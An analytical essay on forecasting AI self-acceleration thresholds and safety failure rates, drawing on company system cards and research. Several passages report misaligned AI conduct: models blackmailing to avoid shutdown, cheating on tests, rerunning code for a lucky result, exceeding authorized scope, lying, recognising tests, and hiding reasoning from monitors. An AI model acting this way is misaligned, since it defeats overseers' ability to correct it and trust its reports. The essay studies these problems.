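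| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of wording | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Speed-up | 2 times | 5 times | "substantially" |
| Baseline | expected rate and fastest extended rate, both without significant AI help | progress in 2024 | historical rates |
| Duration | a year, by the company's definition of doubling | several months | not stated |
| Expected speed-up counts | yes | no | no |

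Anthropic's threshold is the only one of the three that a company can cross based on a projection. The other two describe an acceleration that has already happened.

Anthropic's threshold became harder to cross between April and July. The April version quoted by Anterola and colleagues compared progress only with the expected rate, not with the fastest rate observed. It also applied if continued progress "could" lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the July version applies only if this "seems likely".

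### One extra year of progress

Doubling the rate for a year and multiplying it by five for three months look like very different standards, but they add the same amount of progress:

extra progress = (speed-up − 1) × duration

For Anthropic's threshold, the extra progress is (2 − 1) × 1 year, and for OpenAI's it is (5 − 1) × ¼ year, if "several months" means three. Both equal one year of progress at the old pace. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 16 points a year. At double the pace, it rises by 32 points in a year instead of 16, and at five times the pace, it rises by 20 points in three months instead of 4. Either way, the index ends up 16 points above its old trend line. Anterola and colleagues show that the result also holds for measures that grow exponentially, such as METR's time horizon, if "rate" means the exponential growth rate.

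Both thresholds are equally well protected against noise because they are the same distance from the old line. If each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, the gain between two models has a standard error of 2.8. Chance alone would almost never add 16 points to that gain. A rule that required only a doubling over three months would be much weaker, because it would need just 4 extra points, and a gain that much larger would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

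The two thresholds are still not interchangeable. A company that progressed at four times the old pace for a year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing a fivefold threshold.

The equivalence also assumes a common baseline. OpenAI uses 2024, while Anthropic's policy used the period from 2018 to 2024 until the policy changed in early 2026. Progress on Epoch AI's public index sped up in 2024, so the choice of baseline changes the threshold. Double the older pace is 16.6 points a year, which the industry has nearly reached, while five times the newer pace is 77.5 points a year.

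### A test that outsiders can calculate

Anterola and colleagues turn these promises into one threshold, which a company crosses when AI progress is at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They chose the fivefold limit because reaching it takes more advanced AI than doubling the rate for a year. A company that accepts either standard should therefore accept this threshold as a minimum.

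The test compares a new model with an earlier model from the same company:

rate = (new score − earlier score) / time between releases

The company has crossed the threshold if this rate is at least five times the baseline rate and the two models were released at least three months apart. Each model must have set a company record when it came out. If the previous record-setter came out less than three months before the new model, the evaluator uses an earlier record-setter instead. Anterola and colleagues suggest using ECI for the scores, since METR's horizons were already close to the limit of its tasks.

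They tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores on Anthropic's internal version of ECI that they had read off a chart.

| Interval | Gain in points | Days | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138), the baseline | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (145) to Mythos Preview (161) | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (152) to Mythos Preview (161) | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

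Only the ratio of 2.7 counts, because Opus 4.6 was two months old. Neither ratio reaches 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 instead of 161 to cross the threshold. Errors of one point in reading the two scores would put the ratio between 2.3 and 3.0, still below 5.

Mythos Preview was still more than halfway to an extra year of progress. At the baseline rate, Anthropic would have gained 6 points in those 134 days. It gained 16, and the extra 10 points would have taken about seven more months at that rate.

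### Anthropic's slope ratio and the return to the line

Anthropic made its own calculation in the system card for Mythos Preview. It took the best score of each record-setting model, fitted a line with one bend, and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. It did this once for each of the three models before Mythos Preview, placing the bend at that model. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

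The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the bend is at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6. In the second case, Mythos Preview is the only model after the bend, so the steeper slope depends almost entirely on one score and one release date. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one would have been about 2.1 instead of 4.3.

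Anthropic also repeated the analysis without certain groups of benchmarks and models. It recalculated the index for each past release date from the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a change of pace when it comes out. Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up, but that the size of the speedup varied considerably with the method. It did not know whether later models would continue the faster trend.

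Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 system card fits a straight line through Anthropic's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 lies about 1 point above that line, within the usual scatter, while Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it. At that slope, Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of the line and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead.

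These figures also suggest that the ratio of 2.7 is too high. If Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, the line was at about 150 when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which scored 145. Either Opus 4.5 was unusually weak or one of the numbers is off by a few points (the two system cards may use slightly different versions of the index). Measured from the line instead of from Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview's gain is about 29 points a year, or 1.8 times the baseline of Anterola and colleagues. A rate calculated from two models depends on how far each one is from the line, and a weak starting model makes its successor's progress look faster.

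Opus 4.7's position shows that the jump did not extend to all of Anthropic's new models. It is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview speeds up research, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of that model for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it set no record and does not affect either test.

When a jump comes at the end of the data, a fitted line can't show whether it is a one-time gain or a lasting change of slope. The next record-setter should be more informative. If Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress then continued at 13.6 points a year, a record-setter six months later would score about 7 points higher, and the ratio would fall from 2.7 to 0.8. If the pace had changed, the ratio would stay high.

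### Attributing the bend

Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, but a slope doesn't show the cause, because a company can also progress faster by hiring more researchers, buying more computers or having a good idea. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances. They reported that the gains the company could identify came from human research, without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic conceded that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

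The company also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it. Any AI contribution to that work came from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect on research will only show in its successors.

Another reason was that progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because promising ideas also have to be tested at scale, which takes computing power. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

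That calculation depends on how strongly progress is assumed to respond to researchers' output. If the rate of progress rises with a fixed power of that output, and doubling the rate takes a 40-fold gain in output, the exponent is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then makes progress 1.3 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.4, the same fourfold gain makes progress 1.74 times as fast, and doubling the rate takes less than a sixfold gain. The fourfold estimate is also uncertain. According to the Opus 4.7 system card, it came from an informal poll with 130 responses, and Anthropic did not expect quick answers to such a question to be reliable.

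Anthropic followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly because, in daily use by staff, it did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. In one case, after it had finished speeding up a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

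Anthropic's automated research tasks could no longer help settle the matter, because recent models outperformed top human performers on nearly all of them. The company was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Outsiders can do little to check such a judgement, though METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before release. The position at OpenAI was worse, according to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The system card for GPT-5.5 describes outside tests of the model's biological and cyber abilities, but none of self-improvement. The critique argues that independent bodies should decide whether a company has crossed this threshold, because the company has a strong commercial interest in continuing.

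Anterola and colleagues suggest that evaluators could attribute a speedup by checking whether scores on AI research tasks are also rising unusually fast, or whether a sudden increase in computing power explains it. More fundamentally, they argue that the cause may not matter. If models improve five times as fast, defenders have a fifth of the time to prepare for each new cyber or biological danger, whether humans or AI did the research. This is a good reason to have a threshold for the overall pace. But a feedback loop calls for different safeguards from a large purchase of computers, because it can keep accelerating progress rather than speeding it up only once.

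Anthropic uses the overall pace of progress only to rule out acceleration. It argues that if progress has not sped up, AI can't have sped it up much. That inference fails if something else slows progress at the same time. Suppose a shortage of computers would have halved a company's progress from 16 to 8 points a year, but AI doubles it back to 16. The slope looks normal even though AI now accounts for half the progress. Under the July policy, this would not cross the threshold, because 16 points a year is double the expected rate of 8 but not double the fastest rate observed.

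### What "twice as fast" depends on

A ratio of two rates requires an interval scale, just as a projected date does. Claude models gained 16 points in the baseline period and another 16 from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, so the ratio of 2.7 is 357 days divided by 134. It measures a speed-up only if going from 145 to 161 represents as much progress as going from 122 to 138. If each point at the higher level represented half as much progress, the ratio would be 1.3. If capability doubled every 5 points, the ratio would be about 65, and Mythos Preview would be far past the limit.

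Anterola and colleagues recommend taking the logarithm of any measure that grows exponentially. In effect, they choose the scale on which past progress was steady. The test then detects departures from a company's usual pattern, so it is a reasonable alarm. But a ratio of 5 on such a scale doesn't show that five times as much of anything is happening.

Anthropic's policy defines a doubling of the rate of progress with an example based on inputs instead of scores. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Twice the rate then means two years' worth of that growth in one year, which is a factor of 81 (not 18). This definition doesn't depend on the spacing of a benchmark scale, but efficiency is hard to estimate, and outsiders rarely know how much computing power a company uses.

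The choice of baseline matters as much as the scale. Suppose progress speeds up by 30% every year and a company always compares it with the year before. The ratio never exceeds 1.3, even though progress is more than six times as fast after seven years. Anterola and colleagues therefore insist on a baseline from a fixed period. With a limit of 5, their test would detect the speed-up in the seventh year.

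The baseline in Anthropic's July wording includes the fastest extended progress observed without significant AI help, so fast progress that the company credits to people can raise the threshold. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gains to human research. If the run from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview counts as three model generations, its rate of 43.6 points a year becomes part of the baseline. Progress would then have to reach 87 points a year to count as double, more than the 82 points required by the fivefold test. The policy doesn't define a generation, so Anthropic could also decide that this run is too short to count.

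Another weakness is that the ratio depends on release dates. A company that gains 25 points in 110 days has a ratio of 5.1 and crosses the threshold. If it waits three more weeks to release the model, the ratio falls to 4.3. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, and suggest external audits if companies delay releases to stay below the threshold.

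The slope of ECI barely changed when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, but evaluators would have to repeat that check as new benchmarks are added. If incomplete elicitation mainly lowers the newest models' scores, the test underestimates acceleration, so any crossing it detects is probably real. If better elicitation would also raise older models' scores, evaluators have to recalculate the baseline.

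Anterola and colleagues also accept that their test measures past progress. The model that crosses the threshold is the product of faster research and has yet to contribute to the next round. They call this conservative, and it does make a false alarm less likely, which may help persuade companies to accept the test as a minimum. But it also makes the alarm late, which is not conservative about safety. By the time a company first meets the fivefold limit, it has made 15 months of normal progress in three. If its safeguards take another six months to build and the pace continues, its models will advance by a further two and a half years' worth of normal progress before the safeguards are ready.

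## Projecting safety performance toward a required level

To estimate when a model will be safe enough, a developer projects its failure rate down to a required level. This rate may be the share of jailbreaks that succeed, of harmful requests the model complies with, or of tasks in which it does something its developer forbade. The arithmetic is the same as for projecting a dangerous capability, but the required rate is often lower than any test can measure, so there is no data for the last part of the projection.

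### Why failures belong on a logarithmic scale

The harm a model causes depends roughly on how many failures occur, which is the failure rate multiplied by the amount of use. Cutting the rate from 10% to 1% removes nine tenths of the failures, and so does cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01%. These two cuts are the same size on a logarithmic scale, but in percentage points the first is 100 times as large.

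A straight line on this scale means that developers keep removing the same share of the remaining failures. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the failure rate fell by a factor of 4.8 from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. If every later generation improved as much, the rate would fall below one in a million after eight more generations.

A logarithmic scale has no zero, so a forecaster can't plot the failure rate of a model that never failed in a test. Leaving that model out discards the best result, and replacing zero with a small number makes the slope depend on the number chosen. Fitting the line to the counts of failures and trials works better, because it can use a count of zero directly.

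### What a test without failures shows

If a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A forecaster can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

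| Required failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Even if Astra had not misbehaved once, the simulation would only have shown a failure rate below about 1 in 18,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 18,000 would mean about 55,000 daily failures, and a rate of 1 in a million would mean 1,000.

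The same limit also restricts projections. Suppose a developer tests each generation of a model on 1,000 prompts, and the true failure rate falls fourfold each time, from 4% to 1%, 0.25% and 0.06%. The first three models fail about 40, 10 and 2 or 3 times, and the fourth has a better than even chance of not failing at all. Reaching a failure rate of one in a million takes five more generations, and each will most likely show zero failures on the test whether or not the trend continues.

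### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than an ordinary test, which records only whether the model misbehaved. A query that the model refuses in every ordinary test may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers can measure this probability by sending the same query many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence.

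Jones and colleagues then estimate the highest elicitation probability among far more queries than they tested. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, such values follow one of three families of distributions. They assume the Gumbel family, partly by analogy with training. Picking the best of many queries is a kind of optimisation, and training results improve in a regular way with the amount of optimisation.

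The method has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of the number of queries it takes, on average, to find one that high.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

This is a straight-line projection with the number of queries in place of the date. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on the fitted line it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in queries.

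| Number of queries | Projected probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

An attacker who found the worst of the 100,000 queries would need about 60 attempts on average to get a harmful answer, although a test with 1,000 queries would probably have produced none.

To check the method, the researchers had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must have missed badly. Many of these misses involved probabilities so small that the error made no practical difference.

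Underestimates matter most, because they give a developer false confidence. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of the harmful instructions. In this test, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5.

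The method can also estimate the combined risk from many queries that are each unlikely to succeed. This risk adds up across queries, as it does when an attacker keeps retrying.

To forecast misaligned actions, the researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on a bell curve. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad option more likely than not, the errors were 14 points for their method and 18 for the bell curve. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it has a real choice.

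Jones and colleagues projected to at most a thousand times the number of queries they tested. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion is a millionfold increase, twice as far on a logarithmic scale. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so the results don't cover attackers who change their approach after a refusal. The method projects the behaviour of one fixed model. It can give a developer a better failure estimate for each generation, but the developer still needs a trend across generations to project when models will reach the required level.

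### How engineers project reliability

Engineers have long projected failure rates toward a requirement. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence procurement, describes the usual process as test, analyse and fix. Engineers run a system until it fails, find the cause, change the design and test again. In 1964, J. T. Duane plotted the results of such programmes for aircraft accessories. He divided the total test time so far by the number of failures so far and found that, with both axes logarithmic, this average time between failures rose along a straight line:

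average time between failures = k × (total test time)^β

Here k is a constant and β is the growth exponent. Larry Crow later turned Duane's line into a statistical model in which failures occur randomly at a rate that falls as testing accumulates. Engineers can use the model to calculate confidence bounds and check how well the line fits. It became the standard model in US defence procurement.

*Duane plots*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives a rule of thumb that the exponent β lies between 0.3 for a barely effective programme and 0.6 for the best. To make a system ten times as reliable, engineers have to multiply total testing by 10^(1/β).

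| Growth exponent | Total testing needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 2,150 times as much |
| 0.4 | 316 times as much |
| 0.6 | 46 times as much |

In NIST's worked example, a system fails eight times in 1,500 hours of testing, which take about ten weeks. The average time between failures grows in proportion to testing time raised to the power 0.437, and reaches about 333 hours by the end. Increasing it tenfold would take 194 times as much testing, or about 37 years at the same pace.

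If the failure rate follows a power law in total testing, a forecast by date depends on how fast testing grows. If a developer tests at a constant pace, the failure rate falls more and more slowly on a logarithmic scale plotted against time. It falls in a straight line only if total testing grows exponentially. With an exponent of 0.4 and total testing that doubles every six months, the failure rate falls by 24% every six months and by a factor of ten in a little over four years. AI developers may keep this up for a while because they can run automated tests in parallel, but a straight line over many years assumes that total testing keeps growing exponentially.

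Defence contractors use these models much as an AI developer would. *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a manual from the software company ReliaSoft, explains how to extend the line to the scheduled end of testing to check whether the system will reach its goal on time. The National Research Council describes a plan that aims for 90 hours between failures in development so that the system will achieve 81 in operational tests. The development target is higher because new conditions reveal new failures. An AI developer could likewise set a stricter pass mark in its own tests than it needs in use.

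The reliability models assume that nothing changes between tests except the fixes. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair in the cold and then test in the heat, where it may fail more often even though it has fewer faults. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* says that Crow's model is meant to track reliability within one phase of testing, not across phases. A new generation of AI models departs much further from this assumption, because the developer has trained a different and more capable system instead of repairing the old one, and the testers usually bring new attacks.

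The line can flatten even within one programme. In the NASA paper *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* (2022), Harry Jones argues that reliability growth usually stops once the failure rate is low enough, leaving a constant rate from rare or uncorrectable causes. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, and half a percentage point of that is uncorrectable, while each generation halves the rest. The first three generations fail 10%, 5.3% and 2.9% of the time, which looks almost straight on a logarithmic chart. Extending that line gives a required rate of 0.4% about three generations later, but the model's actual failure rate never falls below 0.5%.

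### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Civil aircraft must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Engineers can perhaps build computers that reliable, but *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that nobody can demonstrate that level of reliability by testing.

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the chance of its running for another t hours without failing is

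t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that the program will fail within the next 1,000. For even odds of running another billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

An observer who starts with a strong belief in the program needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failing. To reach that conclusion, the observer has to believe it almost from the start.

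Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. In tests of a command and control system, total testing grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. This corresponds to a growth exponent of about 0.53. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and for some large programs the average fix eventually brings no improvement.

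Even a perfect track record leaves some chance that the next model falls short. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the chance that the eleventh falls short is therefore about 8%, even assuming it resembles the others.

Littlewood and Strigini propose designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The same approach can be applied to AI. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses one in 1,000 of those cases, misbehavior would get past the monitor in one task in a million. Testers could check each part with about 3,000 trials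 instead of three million.

This works only if the model and the monitor fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for every team. If the model misbehaves in one in 1,000 cases and the monitor misses one in ten of those, the two together let through one in 10,000. Testers therefore have to measure the monitor on the kinds of misbehaviour the model shows, which are rare.

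### Published safety scores across model generations

Few published series of safety scores are long enough to fit a line to. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the best known come from OpenAI and from Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic.

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) relies mainly on automated audits. One AI model tries to get the tested model to misbehave in an invented situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people. Another AI model then rates the conversation.

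| Measure | Models compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra | 41% to 8.5% |
| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra | roughly halved |
| How easily OpenAI can monitor the model's reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra | worse |
| Anthropic's automated audits | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | better at each step |

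The first two measures compare the same models but give different projections. Failures would fall a thousandfold in five generations at the pace seen in the jailbreak tests, but in ten at the pace seen in the flags.

The audit scores have no natural unit. Anthropic cautioned that scores from an earlier set of audits depended heavily on a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts. Such scores can rank models tested with the same prompts and judge, but nobody has shown that a given difference in score means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

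The decline in the third row casts some doubt on the second. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the monitor that raises the flags relies on that reasoning, flags could have fallen partly because the monitor now misses some misbehaviour. OpenAI saw Astra evade monitors mainly when told to try, so the effect on ordinary work may be small.

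### How a falling failure rate can mislead

Attackers respond to fixes by looking for new ways in, which doesn't happen when engineers repair a machine. OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks that worked on earlier models and also runs new rounds of automated attacks. The score on old jailbreaks should approach 100% because the company has trained against them. A projection should therefore use new attacks for each model generation, found with similar effort and skill. Effort and skill are hard to hold constant, though, because attackers can use better AI models too.

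Models may also recognise tests and behave better in them. Suppose every generation misbehaves in 8% of real cases but never in a test it recognises. If the first generation recognises no tests, the second recognises half and the third recognises three quarters, the measured failure rates are 8%, 4% and 2%. On a logarithmic chart, these rates form a straight line toward safety, although the real rate stays at 8%.

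Leike considers this a minor part of Anthropic's gains. Anthropic estimated the effect by examining models' internal workings. It also found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. The resulting model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. If the good behavior had only been pretense, the model should have looked worse once it was less aware of tests. This is good evidence for one model, and Leike makes no such claim for other companies' models.

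Training a model against a test makes the test's results less useful for forecasting. After experiments in which models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down, Anthropic created training data to reduce this kind of behaviour. Leike reports that its rate has been "essentially 0" since Sonnet 4.5. That is a real improvement, but the result is now mainly evidence that the training worked on cases like those in the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A developer could make projections more reliable by keeping some tests away from everyone who trains the model and projecting only from those.

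Finally, the trend can reverse. Leike recalls that several early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning behaved in worrying ways: Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and early snapshots of Opus 4 set records for deception. In 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about them. A line through those models would have projected steadily worse behaviour, but the scores improved within months.

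In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported that the earlier Astra model was better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a straight line through those two models would have predicted further improvement. Without published scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than Astra or OpenAI raised its standard, but the projected release date would have been wrong in either case.

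Anthropic's rating of alignment risk also worsened in 2026, from "very low" to "low". The ratings are ordinal, so a forecaster can't calculate a rate of change from them and extend it. The rating can worsen even while misbehaviour becomes rarer, because a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves.

### When the required level moves

If harm per failure or the amount of use grows, the acceptable failure rate shrinks. The wait then depends on the difference between two rates of change:

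years to wait = ln(current rate / required rate) / (yearly fall in ln of current rate − yearly fall in ln of required rate)

Suppose a model fails 100 times as often as a safety requirement allows, and developers cut its failure rate fourfold each year. If the requirement stays fixed, the model meets it in 3.3 years. If the allowed failure rate halves every year, the ratio between the two rates only halves each year, so the model takes 6.6 years. If the allowed rate also falls fourfold each year, the model never meets the requirement, even though its failure rate keeps falling.

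*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly describes models as having become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its graphs only illustrate the author's intuitions, so they give no rates for the formula. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also compared two rates when he explained the company's pause in August. He said OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities "were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

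### Leike and Hubinger on where the trend leads

Leike concludes from the falling audit scores that alignment increasingly looks solvable. His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are fairly well aligned, but he expects the problem to become much harder, so the two disagree mainly about how far anyone can extrapolate from the data.

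Hubinger's main reason is that developers have so far worked with models whose behaviour people can check. If a person can see that a model did something wrong, the developer can correct the model and test it again. That feedback becomes unreliable when the model is smarter than its overseers. The misaligned behaviour found so far has also been easy to spot because the models wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning. More capable models may hide such intentions better, and Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognising tests.

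Hubinger still worries most about a kind of training that developers have barely begun. Teaching a model to run a business for months, for example, rewards it for gathering resources and influence. A model that acquires its own long-term goals this way would have a reason to behave well in tests so that its developers don't change those goals. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that such training would cause a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25%. Test scores from models that never had this training provide little evidence about that risk.

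Leike accepts much of this. He writes that developers are still working "on easy mode", and that improving a model nobody can understand would be like trying to raise a score on a test one can neither see nor fully trust. But he thinks the trend doesn't have to last that long, because developers need only a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. People could still read and understand its work, and it could then help solve the harder problem. He expects a gradual transition, in which developers adjust their safeguards with each new model.

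Hubinger also supports this plan, but he doubts that it removes the difficulty. The hard problems may appear while research still depends on people, or too little time may remain once the automated researcher is ready. A commenter on Leike's essay adds that human scientists can correct each other's errors because separate groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, much like the separately written programs that failed on the same inputs.

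Leike has the better case for the next few models, as long as people can check the models' behaviour and the developer refits the line after each one. His audit scores can't support a longer projection, because they all come from models that precede the harder stage Hubinger expects. At that stage, a low failure rate could mean either that the model is safe or that the test misses its failures.

One way to tell these apart is Hubinger's proposal to build models with deliberate, known misalignment and use them to study methods for detecting and fixing it. If an audit finds only half of the planted problems, the true failure rate is probably at least twice the rate it reports, because problems that develop on their own may be harder to find than planted ones. Repeating this test for each model generation would show whether failures are falling or the audit is missing more of them.
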